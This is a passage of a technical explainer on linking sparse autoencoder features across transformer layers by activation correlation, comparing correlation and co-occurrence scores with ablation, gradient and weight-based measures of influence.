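# Direct attribution by activation correlation between sparse autoencoder features: what it measures and where it misleads

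## Features, layers and the idea of linking features by correlation

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers stand for and how the model computes with them. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rewrites the numbers at one point inside the model as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are called features. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as the word "panic", a mention of Estonia or a date. Even a small model yields several hundred thousand features across its layers, which raises the question of which features in the early layers bring about which features in the later ones.

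Direct attribution by activation correlation takes little compute to estimate whether one feature influences another. Researchers run a sample of text through the model, record how strongly each feature activates at each token (a word or piece of a word), and treat a strong correlation between a feature in an earlier layer and one in a later layer as a sign that the first influences the second. The method has no established name, and papers that use it refer to feature similarity, coactivation or correlational graphs. Whether a correlation is good evidence of influence depends on how the model passes information from layer to layer and how much of that information a sparse autoencoder (SAE) captures.

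### The residual stream

The models in question are transformers. A transformer replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position on its own. Neither of them overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) expresses in two steps:

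$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

Here $l$ indexes the layers, $t$ the token positions and $h$ the attention heads, which operate in parallel within each attention sublayer. Each of the two steps adds a sublayer's output to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers.

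*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" from it by applying a linear projection and "writes" to it by adding a vector. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it, and there are hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by reading a direction and writing back its negative.

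An early layer can therefore affect a late one in more than one way. The late layer may read the early layer's output directly, or a layer in between may read that output, compute something new from it and write the result. The direct route can connect two layers however many lie between them. Elhage and colleagues describe this connection with "virtual weights", which they get by multiplying the output weights of the earlier layer by the input weights of the later one.

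### What a sparse autoencoder does

The residual stream vector has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Single entries rarely have a clear meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the model represents more concepts than the vector has entries and so must spread each concept over many of them. An SAE is trained to separate the concepts by finding a dictionary of directions that can express every vector as a sum of only a few directions. This method assumes that only a few concepts are present at any one token.

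McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard form. For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, an encoder computes the feature activations and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x}(f) = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, one per feature, and $M$ is much larger than $n$. Each feature owns one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, its encoder direction, which determines what the feature detects, and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction, which is what the feature contributes to the rebuilt vector. (McDougall and colleagues call the learned entries "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts that the model itself is supposed to represent. Most of the literature on linking them says "feature" for both.)

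The value inside the brackets is the pre-activation, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into the activation. McDougall and colleagues use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own positive threshold, keeps values above it and sets the rest to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a pre-activation of 2.1 stays 2.1 and a pre-activation of 0.3 becomes 0. Another common function, TopK, keeps the $K$ largest values at each token and sets the others to zero. With either function, most features are exactly zero at most tokens.

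Training balances two demands:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}(f(x)) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active feature. Neither term rewards features for being interpretable or for being used in the model's computation. Researchers hope that sparsity will produce features with both properties, and it often seems to.

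The reconstruction is never perfect. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, keep the remainder in view by writing the activation vector as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a constant bias and $\epsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance. A bigger dictionary helps only up to a point. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* starts from an observation by Gao and colleagues that the error falls with the size of the dictionary towards a constant instead of towards zero.

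Later layers of the model take all of $x$ as input, including the error. But whatever is in the error has no feature, and so no activation to record. Any graph that links only features therefore leaves out part of what passes from one layer to the next.

### Why features arrive without connections

The training loss above includes activations from only one layer. Researchers normally train a separate SAE, with its own dictionary, for each layer. The numbering of features within a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 3465 of layer 4 is no more related to feature 3465 of layer 5 than to any other feature of layer 5. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) concludes that such an SAE cannot by itself show which concepts two layers share.

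Researchers train SAEs one layer at a time partly because a single model covering many layers would be large. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They also trained crosscoders, SAE variants that learn one dictionary for several layers at once. A crosscoder's decoder needs weights for every pair of layers, so its size grows with the square of the number of layers, and the released crosscoders cover only four layers of each Gemma model.

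Many features overlap across layers. When McDougall and colleagues tried to initialize their multi-layer models by concatenating single-layer SAEs, they found that features from different layers often represented roughly the same concept. The dictionaries do not record which features match. More methods now build these links into training, but most researchers have only ordinary SAEs available, and *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) still describes following a feature into later layers as difficult with those.

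### The task, and the expensive way of doing it

The task is to determine whether a feature in one layer (the upstream feature) influences a feature in a later layer (the downstream feature). It does if changing the upstream feature's activation, while keeping the text the same, would change the downstream feature's activation.

The straightforward way to test what a feature affects is to ablate it. The experimenter sets the feature's activation to zero during a run and records what changes later in the model, much as someone might switch off a fuse to see which lamps go out.

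In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) measured how removing one feature affects another in a later layer of GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model from 2019. They ran a batch of text normally and stored the downstream activations and the reconstruction error at the upstream layer. They then reran the text, encoded the residual stream with the SAE, set one feature to zero, decoded, added the stored error back, and let the model continue from there. Adding the error back keeps the SAE's inaccuracy from being mistaken for an effect of the feature.

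Ablating every upstream feature takes a large number of runs, because each feature needs its own run to keep its effects separate from those of the others. The SAEs for GPT-2 small have 24,576 features per layer, and eleven of its layers are followed by another layer. That makes about 270,000 features to ablate, each over enough text for the feature to activate, and Balcells and colleagues ablated a sample of them.

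Marks and colleagues use less computation by estimating what an intervention would do from gradients, the model's derivatives, without carrying it out. In its simplest form, the method covers every feature at once with two forward passes, which run the model on a text, and one backward pass, which then computes the derivatives. However, it estimates effects on a chosen output, using inputs picked to bring out a particular behaviour, such as whether the model prefers "is" or "are" after a given subject. The result is a graph for that behaviour rather than a map of the whole model.

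### The shortcut

The correlational approach links features by comparing their activations, without intervening on the model. Balcells and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection, through GPT-2 small and its SAEs. For every pair of features in adjacent layers, more than six billion pairs, they computed four measures of how closely the two activations are related, including Pearson correlation. Each pair above a chosen cut-off becomes an edge in a graph.

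One chain in that graph starts in layer 0 with a feature that an automatic labeller described as terms related to panic and anxiety. It runs through five more features, one per layer, with labels such as 'instances of the word "panic"' and "words related to a sense of urgency or crisis". The correlation between each feature and the next is at least 0.96. The chain looks like one piece of information travelling up through the model.

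Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply the idea on a much smaller scale in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They give Gemma 2 2B a short prompt that lists a few countries with their capitals and asks for one more. They then draw an arrow from a feature in one layer to a feature in the next when the Pearson correlation between them, across the tokens of that single prompt, exceeds 0.9. After removing features that fire on many kinds of text, they are left with clusters that they can associate with concepts such as China or capital cities.

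Linking features by correlation is appealing because it needs only forward passes, with no gradients or reruns, and one pass through the text covers all the features. Storage is manageable too. Twelve layers of activations over 10 million tokens come to about 3 trillion numbers, but Balcells and colleagues process a few thousand tokens at a time, update running sums and discard the activations. Deng and colleagues call their version "lightweight".

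The larger attraction of correlation, at least for Balcells and colleagues, is that their graph summarises a whole corpus, whereas a causal graph in the style of Marks and colleagues describes only the inputs it was computed from. The single-prompt version loses this advantage. Correlation can also link features in layers any distance apart, because it needs only each feature's recorded activations. In practice, both groups score only neighbouring layers. Scoring every pair of layers in GPT-2 small would take 66 comparisons of whole dictionaries instead of 11, but the method would be the same.

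The drawback is that activations can correlate for reasons other than influence. When it rains, people open umbrellas and drivers turn on their wipers. The two correlate strongly, but taking away the umbrellas would not stop the wipers. Rain is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together without either acting on the other.

The input text can be a common cause of activity in two SAE features. The word "panic" affects many directions in the residual stream, and two features in successive layers might each respond to a different one. They would then fire on the same tokens, but ablating the first would leave the second unchanged. Balcells and colleagues concede that correlated features could in principle fire through unrelated mechanisms, but they think it more plausible that the downstream feature fires because of the upstream one. That seems a reasonable assumption about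 the model for a chain like the one about panic, but the correlation alone does not establish it.

### Two meanings of "direct"

In "direct attribution by activation correlation", "direct" means that researchers compute the score from recorded activations, without an intervention or a gradient. The word does not describe the path by which one feature affects another.

In work on attribution graphs, the same word is used to make such a claim. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features contributed to a model's output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds its graphs from a relative of the SAE that imitates the model's MLPs, and holds the attention patterns fixed so that each feature's contribution to a later feature's pre-activation is linear. The weight of an edge is the source feature's activation multiplied by a fixed connection strength. It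 counts only effects that reach the target without passing through another feature. Effects that pass through other features are indirect, and the graph shows them as paths of several edges.

In one example, the model completes an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", with the first N already given. Features for the word "Digital" affect the output indirectly by promoting features for saying its first letter in the right place, which then promote the output "DAG". The "Digital" features also have an edge straight to the output, which represents their direct effect.

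A correlation score does not distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. Suppose feature A drives feature B at the same token, B drives feature C, and A affects C only through B. An attribution graph would contain edges from A to B and from B to C, but none from A to C. The activations of A and C may still correlate strongly, in which case a graph built on correlations across those layers would connect them.

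## How the correlation score is computed and what the number says

### From text to a table of scores

To get from text to a graph, Balcells and colleagues read the residual stream at the input of each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers and pass it through the SAE for that layer. They then compare the activations of every feature with those of every feature one layer up. The 10 million tokens go through in batches of 32 sequences with 128 tokens each. Write $a_n$ and $b_n$ for the activations of an upstream and a downstream feature at token $n$, and $N$ for the number of tokens. Each batch adds to running sums of $a_n$, $b_n$, $a_n^2$, $b_n^2$ and $a_n b_n$. After the last batch, the Pearson correlation is

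$$r = \frac{N\sum a_n b_n - \sum a_n \sum b_n}{\sqrt{N\sum a_n^2 - \left(\sum a_n\right)^2}\;\sqrt{N\sum b_n^2 - \left(\sum b_n\right)^2}}$$

The sum of products takes the most computation because it has to be calculated separately for every pair of features. Two neighbouring layers with 24,576 features each make about 604 million pairs.

The other three measures count the tokens at which a feature is active and ignore how strongly it activates. For these, Balcells and colleagues treat a feature as active when its activation is at least 20% of the highest value it reached in a sample of 17.5 million tokens. A single cut-off for all features would work badly because their maxima differ so much that one feature might never reach it while another might exceed it almost everywhere. However, a single unusually strong activation raises a feature's relative cut-off for all other tokens.

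This produces four scores for each of 6.6 billion pairs, about 100 GB in total. Most scores are close to zero, and Balcells and colleagues set every score below 0.1 to zero before further processing. This can remove closely related pairs when one feature fires much more often than the other.

### The measures

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well a straight line describes the relation between two activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses the same score to match features between SAE dictionaries of different sizes, and notes that it weights every example equally, including those with zero activation. The score also depends on the choice of text.

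A high correlation between sparse features is mainly evidence that they fire on the same tokens, because the score includes all the tokens where both are zero. Suppose two features fire on the same 1,000 tokens out of a million, and on those tokens their strengths vary independently, with a standard deviation of half the mean. Their Pearson correlation is still 0.80, because both are silent on the remaining 999,000 tokens and well above zero on the same 1,000.

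The counting measures look at this overlap alone. Let $n_u$ be the number of tokens at which the upstream feature is active, $n_d$ the number for the downstream feature, and $n_{ud}$ the number at which both are active. Then

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_u + n_d - n_{ud}} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_u} \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_d}$$

Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. It is high only when the two features are active on nearly the same tokens, so it is a natural test for duplicates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) uses it this way within a single dictionary, treating a feature as potentially redundant if its Jaccard similarity to its closest sibling exceeds 0.5.

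Sufficiency is how often the downstream feature is active when the upstream feature is. Necessity is how often the upstream feature is active when the downstream feature is. Despite their names, both are only conditional frequencies, and a common cause can raise them as it can raise a correlation.

Researchers can also compute Pearson correlation on the on/off values, in which case it goes by the name of phi coefficient:

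$$\varphi = \frac{N n_{ud} - n_u n_d}{\sqrt{n_u (N - n_u)\, n_d (N - n_d)}}$$

The numerator subtracts the overlap expected by chance, so $\varphi$ is zero for independent features. When both features are rare, the subtraction has little effect and $\varphi$ is close to the geometric mean of sufficiency and necessity.

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) compared $\varphi$ with Jaccard similarity and three other co-occurrence measures on a single layer of Gemma 2 2B. It counted two features as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens, then grouped features that tended to occur together. The groups based on $\varphi$ agreed best with the geometry of the decoder directions. Another of the measures, the simple matching coefficient, is the share of cases in which two features agree, including cases where neither fires, so rare features can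 score high even if they never fire together. Two features that each fire on 1,000 tokens in a million, and never on the same one, would score 0.998.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the rate of joint firing with the rate that chance would produce:

$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{N\, n_{ud}}{n_u\, n_d}$$

A PMI of 0 means that two features fire together as often as they would if they were independent, and each additional point doubles the ratio of observed to expected joint firing. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, uses PMI to link features across layers of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, with genes in place of words. A link counts as strong if its PMI exceeds 3, meaning the features fire together more than eight times as often as chance predicts. Between 97.4% and 99.8%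 of features had at least one strong partner five or six layers later. Kendiukhov calls these features "information highways", which seems too generous because PMI only measures joint firing. Each feature has several thousand candidate partners and almost every feature has a strong link to at least one, so the threshold does little to separate real connections from shared context.

### Two pairs of features

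Two hypothetical pairs of features in a sample of 1,000,000 tokens show how far the measures can diverge. In the equal pair, each feature fires on 1,000 tokens, and they fire together on 800. In the unequal pair, the upstream feature fires on 100,000 tokens, including all 1,000 on which the downstream feature fires.

| Measure | Equal pair | Unequal pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.67 | 0.01 |
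| Sufficiency | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Necessity | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Correlation of on/off values ($\varphi$) | 0.80 | 0.095 |
| PMI | 9.6 | 3.3 |

In the equal pair, the two features are both active at 800 of the 1,200 tokens where either is active, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.67. The other scores between 0 and 1 are all 0.80, and anyone reading them would conclude that the features are closely related.

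The unequal pair might be a broad feature for animals and a narrow one for lambs. The narrow feature never fires without the broad one, so necessity is perfect. The correlation is

$$\varphi = \frac{10^6 \cdot 1{,}000 - 100{,}000 \cdot 1{,}000}{\sqrt{100{,}000 \cdot 900{,}000 \cdot 1{,}000 \cdot 999{,}000}} \approx 0.095$$

A threshold of 0.1 would set this correlation to zero and remove a perfectly necessary partner from the correlation graph. The partner would also drop out of the Jaccard and sufficiency graphs and remain only in the necessity graph.

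Necessity has the opposite problem because it doesn't correct for chance. An upstream feature that fires on half of all tokens has a necessity of about 0.5 even for downstream features that fire independently of it. In the unequal pair, chance alone would give 0.1, so the perfect score is ten times chance, while the equal pair's 0.80 is 800 times chance. PMI reflects this difference, so it ranks the equal pair far ahead.

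The low correlation of the unequal pair follows from the firing rates. A correlation of 1 would require the downstream feature to follow the upstream feature on every token, and here there are 99,000 tokens on which the upstream feature is active and the downstream feature is silent. Let $p_u$ and $p_d$ be the shares of tokens on which the two features fire, with $p_d$ the smaller. Even if the rarer feature never fires alone, $\varphi$ cannot exceed

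$$\varphi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_d\,(1 - p_u)}{p_u\,(1 - p_d)}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_d}{p_u}}$$

where the approximation holds if both features are rare. A feature that fires half as often as its partner can reach about 0.71, and one that fires a tenth as often can reach about 0.32. To get to 0.95, the rarer feature must fire at least 90% as often as the other. The cap is looser for Pearson correlation on the full activations, where an upstream feature that fires often but mostly weakly loses less. It doesn't go away, though.

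Correlation, by contrast, doesn't depend on scale, so doubling all of a feature's activations leaves its Pearson correlations unchanged. This is useful because the size of an activation is partly arbitrary. An SAE with doubled activations and halved decoder directions would produce the same reconstruction. Doubling also leaves Jaccard similarity, sufficiency, necessity and PMI unchanged if the rule for "active" is relative, like the 20% rule, since the maximum doubles too. With a fixed cut-off, such as the activation of 1 that Li and colleagues use, doubling would raise an inactive 0.6 to an active 1.2 and could change these four scores for every pair that includes the feature.

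None of these measures indicates the size of an effect. The best straight line for predicting downstream activation from upstream activation has a slope of $r$ times the ratio of the downstream standard deviation to the upstream one. With a correlation of 0.97, one extra unit of upstream activation might go with a tenth of a unit downstream or with ten units.

### What the graphs showed

Balcells and colleagues call a feature "passed through" if it has a Pearson correlation of 0.95 or more with at least one feature in the next layer. A feature "disappears" if it has no such match in the next layer, and "appears" if it has none in the previous layer. To choose the 0.95 threshold, an experimenter looked at random pairs with correlations near a given score, judged from the automatic labels whether the two features meant the same thing, and moved the threshold up or down until the range of possible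 thresholds was narrow.

By this standard, many features pass through, presumably because the residual stream carries their directions forward. But more than half of the features in each layer appear or disappear, and the share rises to 80% in the later layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest that early layers may build up features that the model uses later and then drops.

These shares probably overstate how much the model's representation changes. If one feature splits into two in the next layer, each firing on half of the original feature's tokens, neither can correlate with the original much above 0.71. The count then includes one disappearance and two appearances, even though all the information is still there.

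Balcells and colleagues also checked whether the next layer still contains the feature but the next SAE fails to express it. For features whose necessity was below 0.4 for every feature in the next layer, they projected that layer's reconstruction error onto the old feature's decoder direction. If the error contained the feature, the projection should have grown with the feature's activation. They saw no evidence of this, and suggest that the features may have split or merged with others. Merging fits their sample better, because a feature that splits cleanly into narrower ones has a necessity near 1 for each of them and would have been excluded from the sample.

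The chain of "panic" features from layer 0 to layer 5 is a clear case of passing through. Neighbouring features correlate at 0.97 to 0.99, so they must be firing on largely the same tokens. The first and last features may be less alike, because the five links guarantee a correlation of only about 0.64 between them. The true value is probably a good deal higher, but a graph that scores only neighbouring layers doesn't include it.

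High correlations were also good for catching bad labels. GPT-3.5 labeled a layer 3 feature "names followed by a country or position", but the layer 4 feature that correlated with it at 0.998 had the label "the word 'aur'". The tokens that activated the layer 3 feature most strongly showed that it too was detecting "aur".

Sufficiency and necessity can be used to look for patterns that resemble logical operations. Balcells and colleagues searched for downstream features with exactly two upstream partners at a score of 0.999 or more. If both partners have a necessity of 0.99, they are active together on at least 98% of the tokens where the downstream feature fires, which resembles a logical AND. In one such group, a feature for countries in the Baltic region and another for place names, especially Estonia, are upstream of a feature for mentions of Estonia. If both partners have high sufficiency,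 the downstream feature nearly always fires when either one does, which resembles a logical OR. In one example, two features for organisations and terms with "Life" in their names are upstream of a general feature for "Life".

When Balcells and colleagues compared such groups by eye, the connections found through necessity and sufficiency made more sense than those found through Pearson correlation or Jaccard similarity, but each score covers only half of the logical relation. A true AND feature fires whenever both inputs are active, and only then. High necessity shows that the feature fires only when both inputs are active, but none of the pairwise scores test whether it fires every time they are. For the OR groups, high sufficiency shows that the feature fires whenever either input is active, but not that it fires only then. Some of the groups may also be trivial. One OR group combines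 a feature for "current status or ongoing actions" with one for "current states or occurrences" to give a feature for the word "currently", and the two inputs could be near-duplicates.

To find larger structures, Balcells and colleagues ran two standard algorithms, Louvain and Leiden, which search for groups of nodes with more connections among themselves than chance would predict. Many of the resulting communities are simple chains with one pass-through feature per layer. Others have several features in the same layer that activate on similar tokens, and some show features becoming more specialised. For example, a feature in layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related feature in layer 4 responds only to court evidence. That community came from the necessity graph, as expected, because the correlation between broad and narrow features is capped.

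The communities depend on choices with no obviously right answer, such as the measure, the cut-off and whether edges are weighted. One Pearson-based community groups features for the names "Allen" and "Adams". These names may well appear in similar places, but it's hard to see either one as a step in computing the other.

### Comparing directions instead of activations

Correlation is easy to confuse with another way of matching features, which uses the SAE's weights and no text at all. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, compare decoder directions. If $v$ is the decoder direction of a feature in one SAE and $w_k$ are the decoder directions in another, all scaled to length 1, the match is the feature

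$$j = \arg\max_k \; (v \cdot w_k)$$

The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Because the residual stream carries directions forward, two features in adjacent layers with nearly the same direction are likely to represent the same information.

Laptev and colleagues work backwards through Gemma 2 2B. For each feature in the residual stream after a layer, they look for the best match in the residual stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. A high score with the earlier residual stream and low scores with the two sublayers suggest that the feature was already there. If only a sublayer has a high score, that sublayer may have created the feature. Balcells and colleagues compare only residual stream features, so their graph doesn't show whether a feature was already there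 or came from a sublayer.

Two features can have a high correlation and a low cosine similarity, or the reverse. A feature that detects the word "panic" and a later one that promotes "attack" as the next word could fire on many of the same tokens but write perpendicular directions, because they contribute different information. Two features could also write similar directions but fire on different tokens, since the encoder and the threshold determine when a feature fires. Correlation also depends on the text sample, whereas the cosine between two decoder directions is fixed once training ends.

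It is less clear how often cosine similarity and activation correlation agree in practice. Laptev and colleagues sampled random tokens from web text, children's stories, mathematical writing and Python code, and recorded which matched predecessors of each active feature were active on the same token. They grouped the features by these results, and the cosine scores differed clearly between groups. For example, features with a high MLP score and a low residual stream score tended to fire together with their MLP match. Laptev and colleagues conclude that similar directions are a good proxy for correlated activations. Their evidence is somewhat weaker than this conclusion, because the test recorded simultaneous activity without computing a correlation, and the largest group consisted of features with no active predecessor among their matches. Li and colleagues offer more direct support, though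 only within single layers. They found that feature pairs with higher cosine similarity had higher $\varphi$, more noticeably in layer 12 than in layer 0. Balcells and colleagues tried matching GPT-2 small's features across layers by cosine similarity, but dropped the method after unpromising early results. One concern was that the internal organisation of the residual stream might change from layer to layer.

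In Geneformer, cosine similarity and PMI give almost opposite results. Kendiukhov found that only 2–3% of features had a match in the next layer with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Only 0.5% of layer 0 features had such a match in layer 6, yet 98.4% had a strong PMI partner in layer 5. Part of this gap comes from the thresholds. A PMI of 3 is easy to reach, as the near-universal pass rate shows, while a cosine of 0.7 is high for a dictionary where the average absolute cosine between two features of the same layer is about 0.04.

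## What it means for one feature to influence another

Researchers use correlation as a substitute for a causal quantity, how much a downstream feature would change if an upstream one were changed. Balcells and colleagues tested their scores against one definition of this quantity, the effect of ablating the upstream feature. Other definitions are just as reasonable, and two features can be strongly connected under one and unconnected under another.

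### The push through the skip connection

Take a downstream feature $j$ in the layer after the upstream one. Its pre-activation $h_j$ is the dot product of its encoder direction $e_j$ with the residual stream, plus a bias:

$$h_j = e_j \cdot x^{(l+1)} + b_j$$

The residual stream at layer $l+1$ is the stream at layer $l$ plus the outputs of the attention sublayer and the MLP, written here as $A$ and $M$:

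$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + A + M$$

The term $x^{(l)}$ reaches the next layer unchanged, by a route called the skip connection. The upstream SAE splits it into features and error, $x^{(l)} = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon$, where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its decoder direction. Substituting this gives

$$h_j = \sum_i f_i\,(v_i \cdot e_j) + e_j \cdot (b + \epsilon) + e_j \cdot (A + M) + b_j$$

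Each upstream feature now has a term of its own. Through the skip connection, feature $i$ contributes

$$f_i\,(v_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the downstream pre-activation. The first factor changes from token to token, while the second depends only on the weights of the two SAEs. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* derives the same product for a related kind of feature and calls the two factors input-dependent and input-invariant.

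Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that setting a feature to zero subtracts its activation $f_i$ times its decoder direction $v_i$ from the residual stream. If the skip connection were the only route to a downstream feature with encoder direction $e_j$, that feature's pre-activation would fall by exactly $f_i\,(v_i \cdot e_j)$.

The product pairs the upstream feature's decoder direction, which it writes, with the encoder direction that the downstream feature reads. Laptev and colleagues compare the two features' decoder directions instead. This makes little difference if each feature's encoder and decoder directions are nearly parallel, and Liu and Deng report that they are closely aligned in the Gemma 2 SAEs. In SAEs where they are not aligned, two features could write similar directions without the first influencing the second.

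### Routes through attention and the MLP

The upstream feature also affects $A$ and $M$. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, takes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and transforms it with a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$. If the weights stay fixed, feature $i$ at token $s$ contributes

$$p_{ts}\, f_i^{(s)} \left(e_j^{\top} W_{OV}\, v_i\right)$$

to feature $j$ at token $t$, where $p_{ts}$ is the weight that the head at token $t$ gives to token $s$. (The formula leaves out the rescaling that the model applies before attention.) As with the skip connection, an activation multiplies a fixed number, but the attention weight now scales the result.

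*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of calculation to explain a GPT-2 small feature that fires on tokens inside square brackets. In the string "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a feature for opening brackets supplied 104% of its activation at a "1", 103% at the "2" and 314% at the "3". On average, about 84% of this contribution came through a single attention head. The opening-bracket feature's share can exceed 100% because other contributions are negative. By the "3", an inner bracket has closed, and a feature for closing brackets contributes negatively through the same head.

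*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) breaks a feature down by attention head in a related way, which it calls "direct feature attribution". This method does not involve correlating activations.

An upstream feature can also change the attention weights. A head computes them by matching a query from the receiving token against keys from the earlier tokens, and features contribute to both. Ge and colleagues write the attention score before normalization as a sum over pairs of features, one from the query side and one from the key side. A feature's effect on the score therefore depends on which features are active at the other token, and no single number describes it.

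The MLP is even harder to analyze, because a feature's effect passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A neuron that responds only when "Michael" and "Jordan" are both present will pass on the effect of a "Michael" feature only in texts where "Jordan" also appears. For a given input, the effect of a small change in feature $i$ on feature $j$ is $e_j^{\top} J_M v_i$, where $J_M$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the MLP's outputs with respect to its inputs. The Jacobian changes with the input.

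Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, combines the routes for a single token position. The slope of $h_j$ with respect to $f_i$ is $e_j^{\top} J v_i$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the whole layer. The skip connection adds the identity matrix to $J$, so $v_i \cdot e_j$ is always part of this slope. The sublayers can reinforce this term, cancel it or reverse the sign of the total slope.

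### A push that leaves no trace

Suppose an upstream feature has an activation of 2, and its decoder has a dot product of 0.3 with the encoder of a downstream feature. The upstream feature then adds 0.6 to the downstream pre-activation through the skip connection. For simplicity, assume that it has no effect through attention or the MLP, and that the downstream feature has a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the result at three tokens where the other contributions to the pre-activation have different totals.

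| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All other contributions | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Push from the upstream feature | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pre-activation | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Activation | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Activation after ablation | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in activation | −0.6 | 0 | −0.8 |

The push is the same at all three tokens. At token 2 it has no visible effect, because the downstream feature is below its threshold with or without the push. At token 3 the activation falls by more than the push, because the ablation takes the feature below its threshold and the remaining 0.2 is also zeroed.

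When we say that one feature influences another, we therefore have to specify whether we mean the second feature's pre-activation or its activation. Correlation scores use activations, so they don't reflect pre-activation changes that stay below the threshold.

### A finite change and a local slope

Ablation changes a feature's activation by a finite and often large amount. The gradient is the slope at the current activation, and multiplying it by the size of the change gives an estimate of the ablation's effect. This estimate is right at token 1, but at token 3 the estimated fall is 0.6 and the true fall is 0.8.

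The gap between the gradient's prediction and the effect of ablation can be wider when one feature suppresses another. Suppose the upstream feature contributes −0.6 to the downstream pre-activation and everything else contributes 0.9. The pre-activation is then 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the slope of the activation is zero and the gradient predicts no change. But ablating the upstream feature would raise the downstream activation from 0 to 0.9.

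Li measured how often such jumps occur in TopK SAEs, where the cut-off depends on all the other features. Across five public pairs of SAEs for small Pythia models, removing one upstream feature changed which downstream features were active in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for roughly three quarters or more of the squared change in activations.

For one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, the gradient estimate kept the original set of active features and had a median error of 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Adding the predicted changes to all the pre-activations and then choosing the top $K$ again reduced the error to 0.121. The original estimate had an error of 0.017 when Li lowered the upstream activation by only 10%. Its error was also low, at 0.075, for full ablations in a pair of SAEs whose only threshold is at zero, so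 that features switch on and off without a jump.

The jumps that gradients miss are partly a product of the SAE, because the model has no TopK step and its residual stream changes smoothly. Li inserted both sets of predicted activations into Pythia-70M and compared the resulting change in the model's preference between verb forms with the change the ablation caused. The prediction with the re-chosen features had a mean error of 0.285, against 0.146 for the plain gradient estimate and 0.237 for predicting no change. Inside the model, a change in the reconstruction error offsets much of the jump. This result covers one task and one pair of layers, but it suggests that a method can accurately describe how one feature changes another and still describe the model's behavior poorly.

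### Total and direct effects

The total effect of an upstream feature on a downstream feature is how much the downstream feature changes when the upstream one is changed and everything in between is allowed to change as a result. The direct effect is the part that does not pass through other features in the graph.

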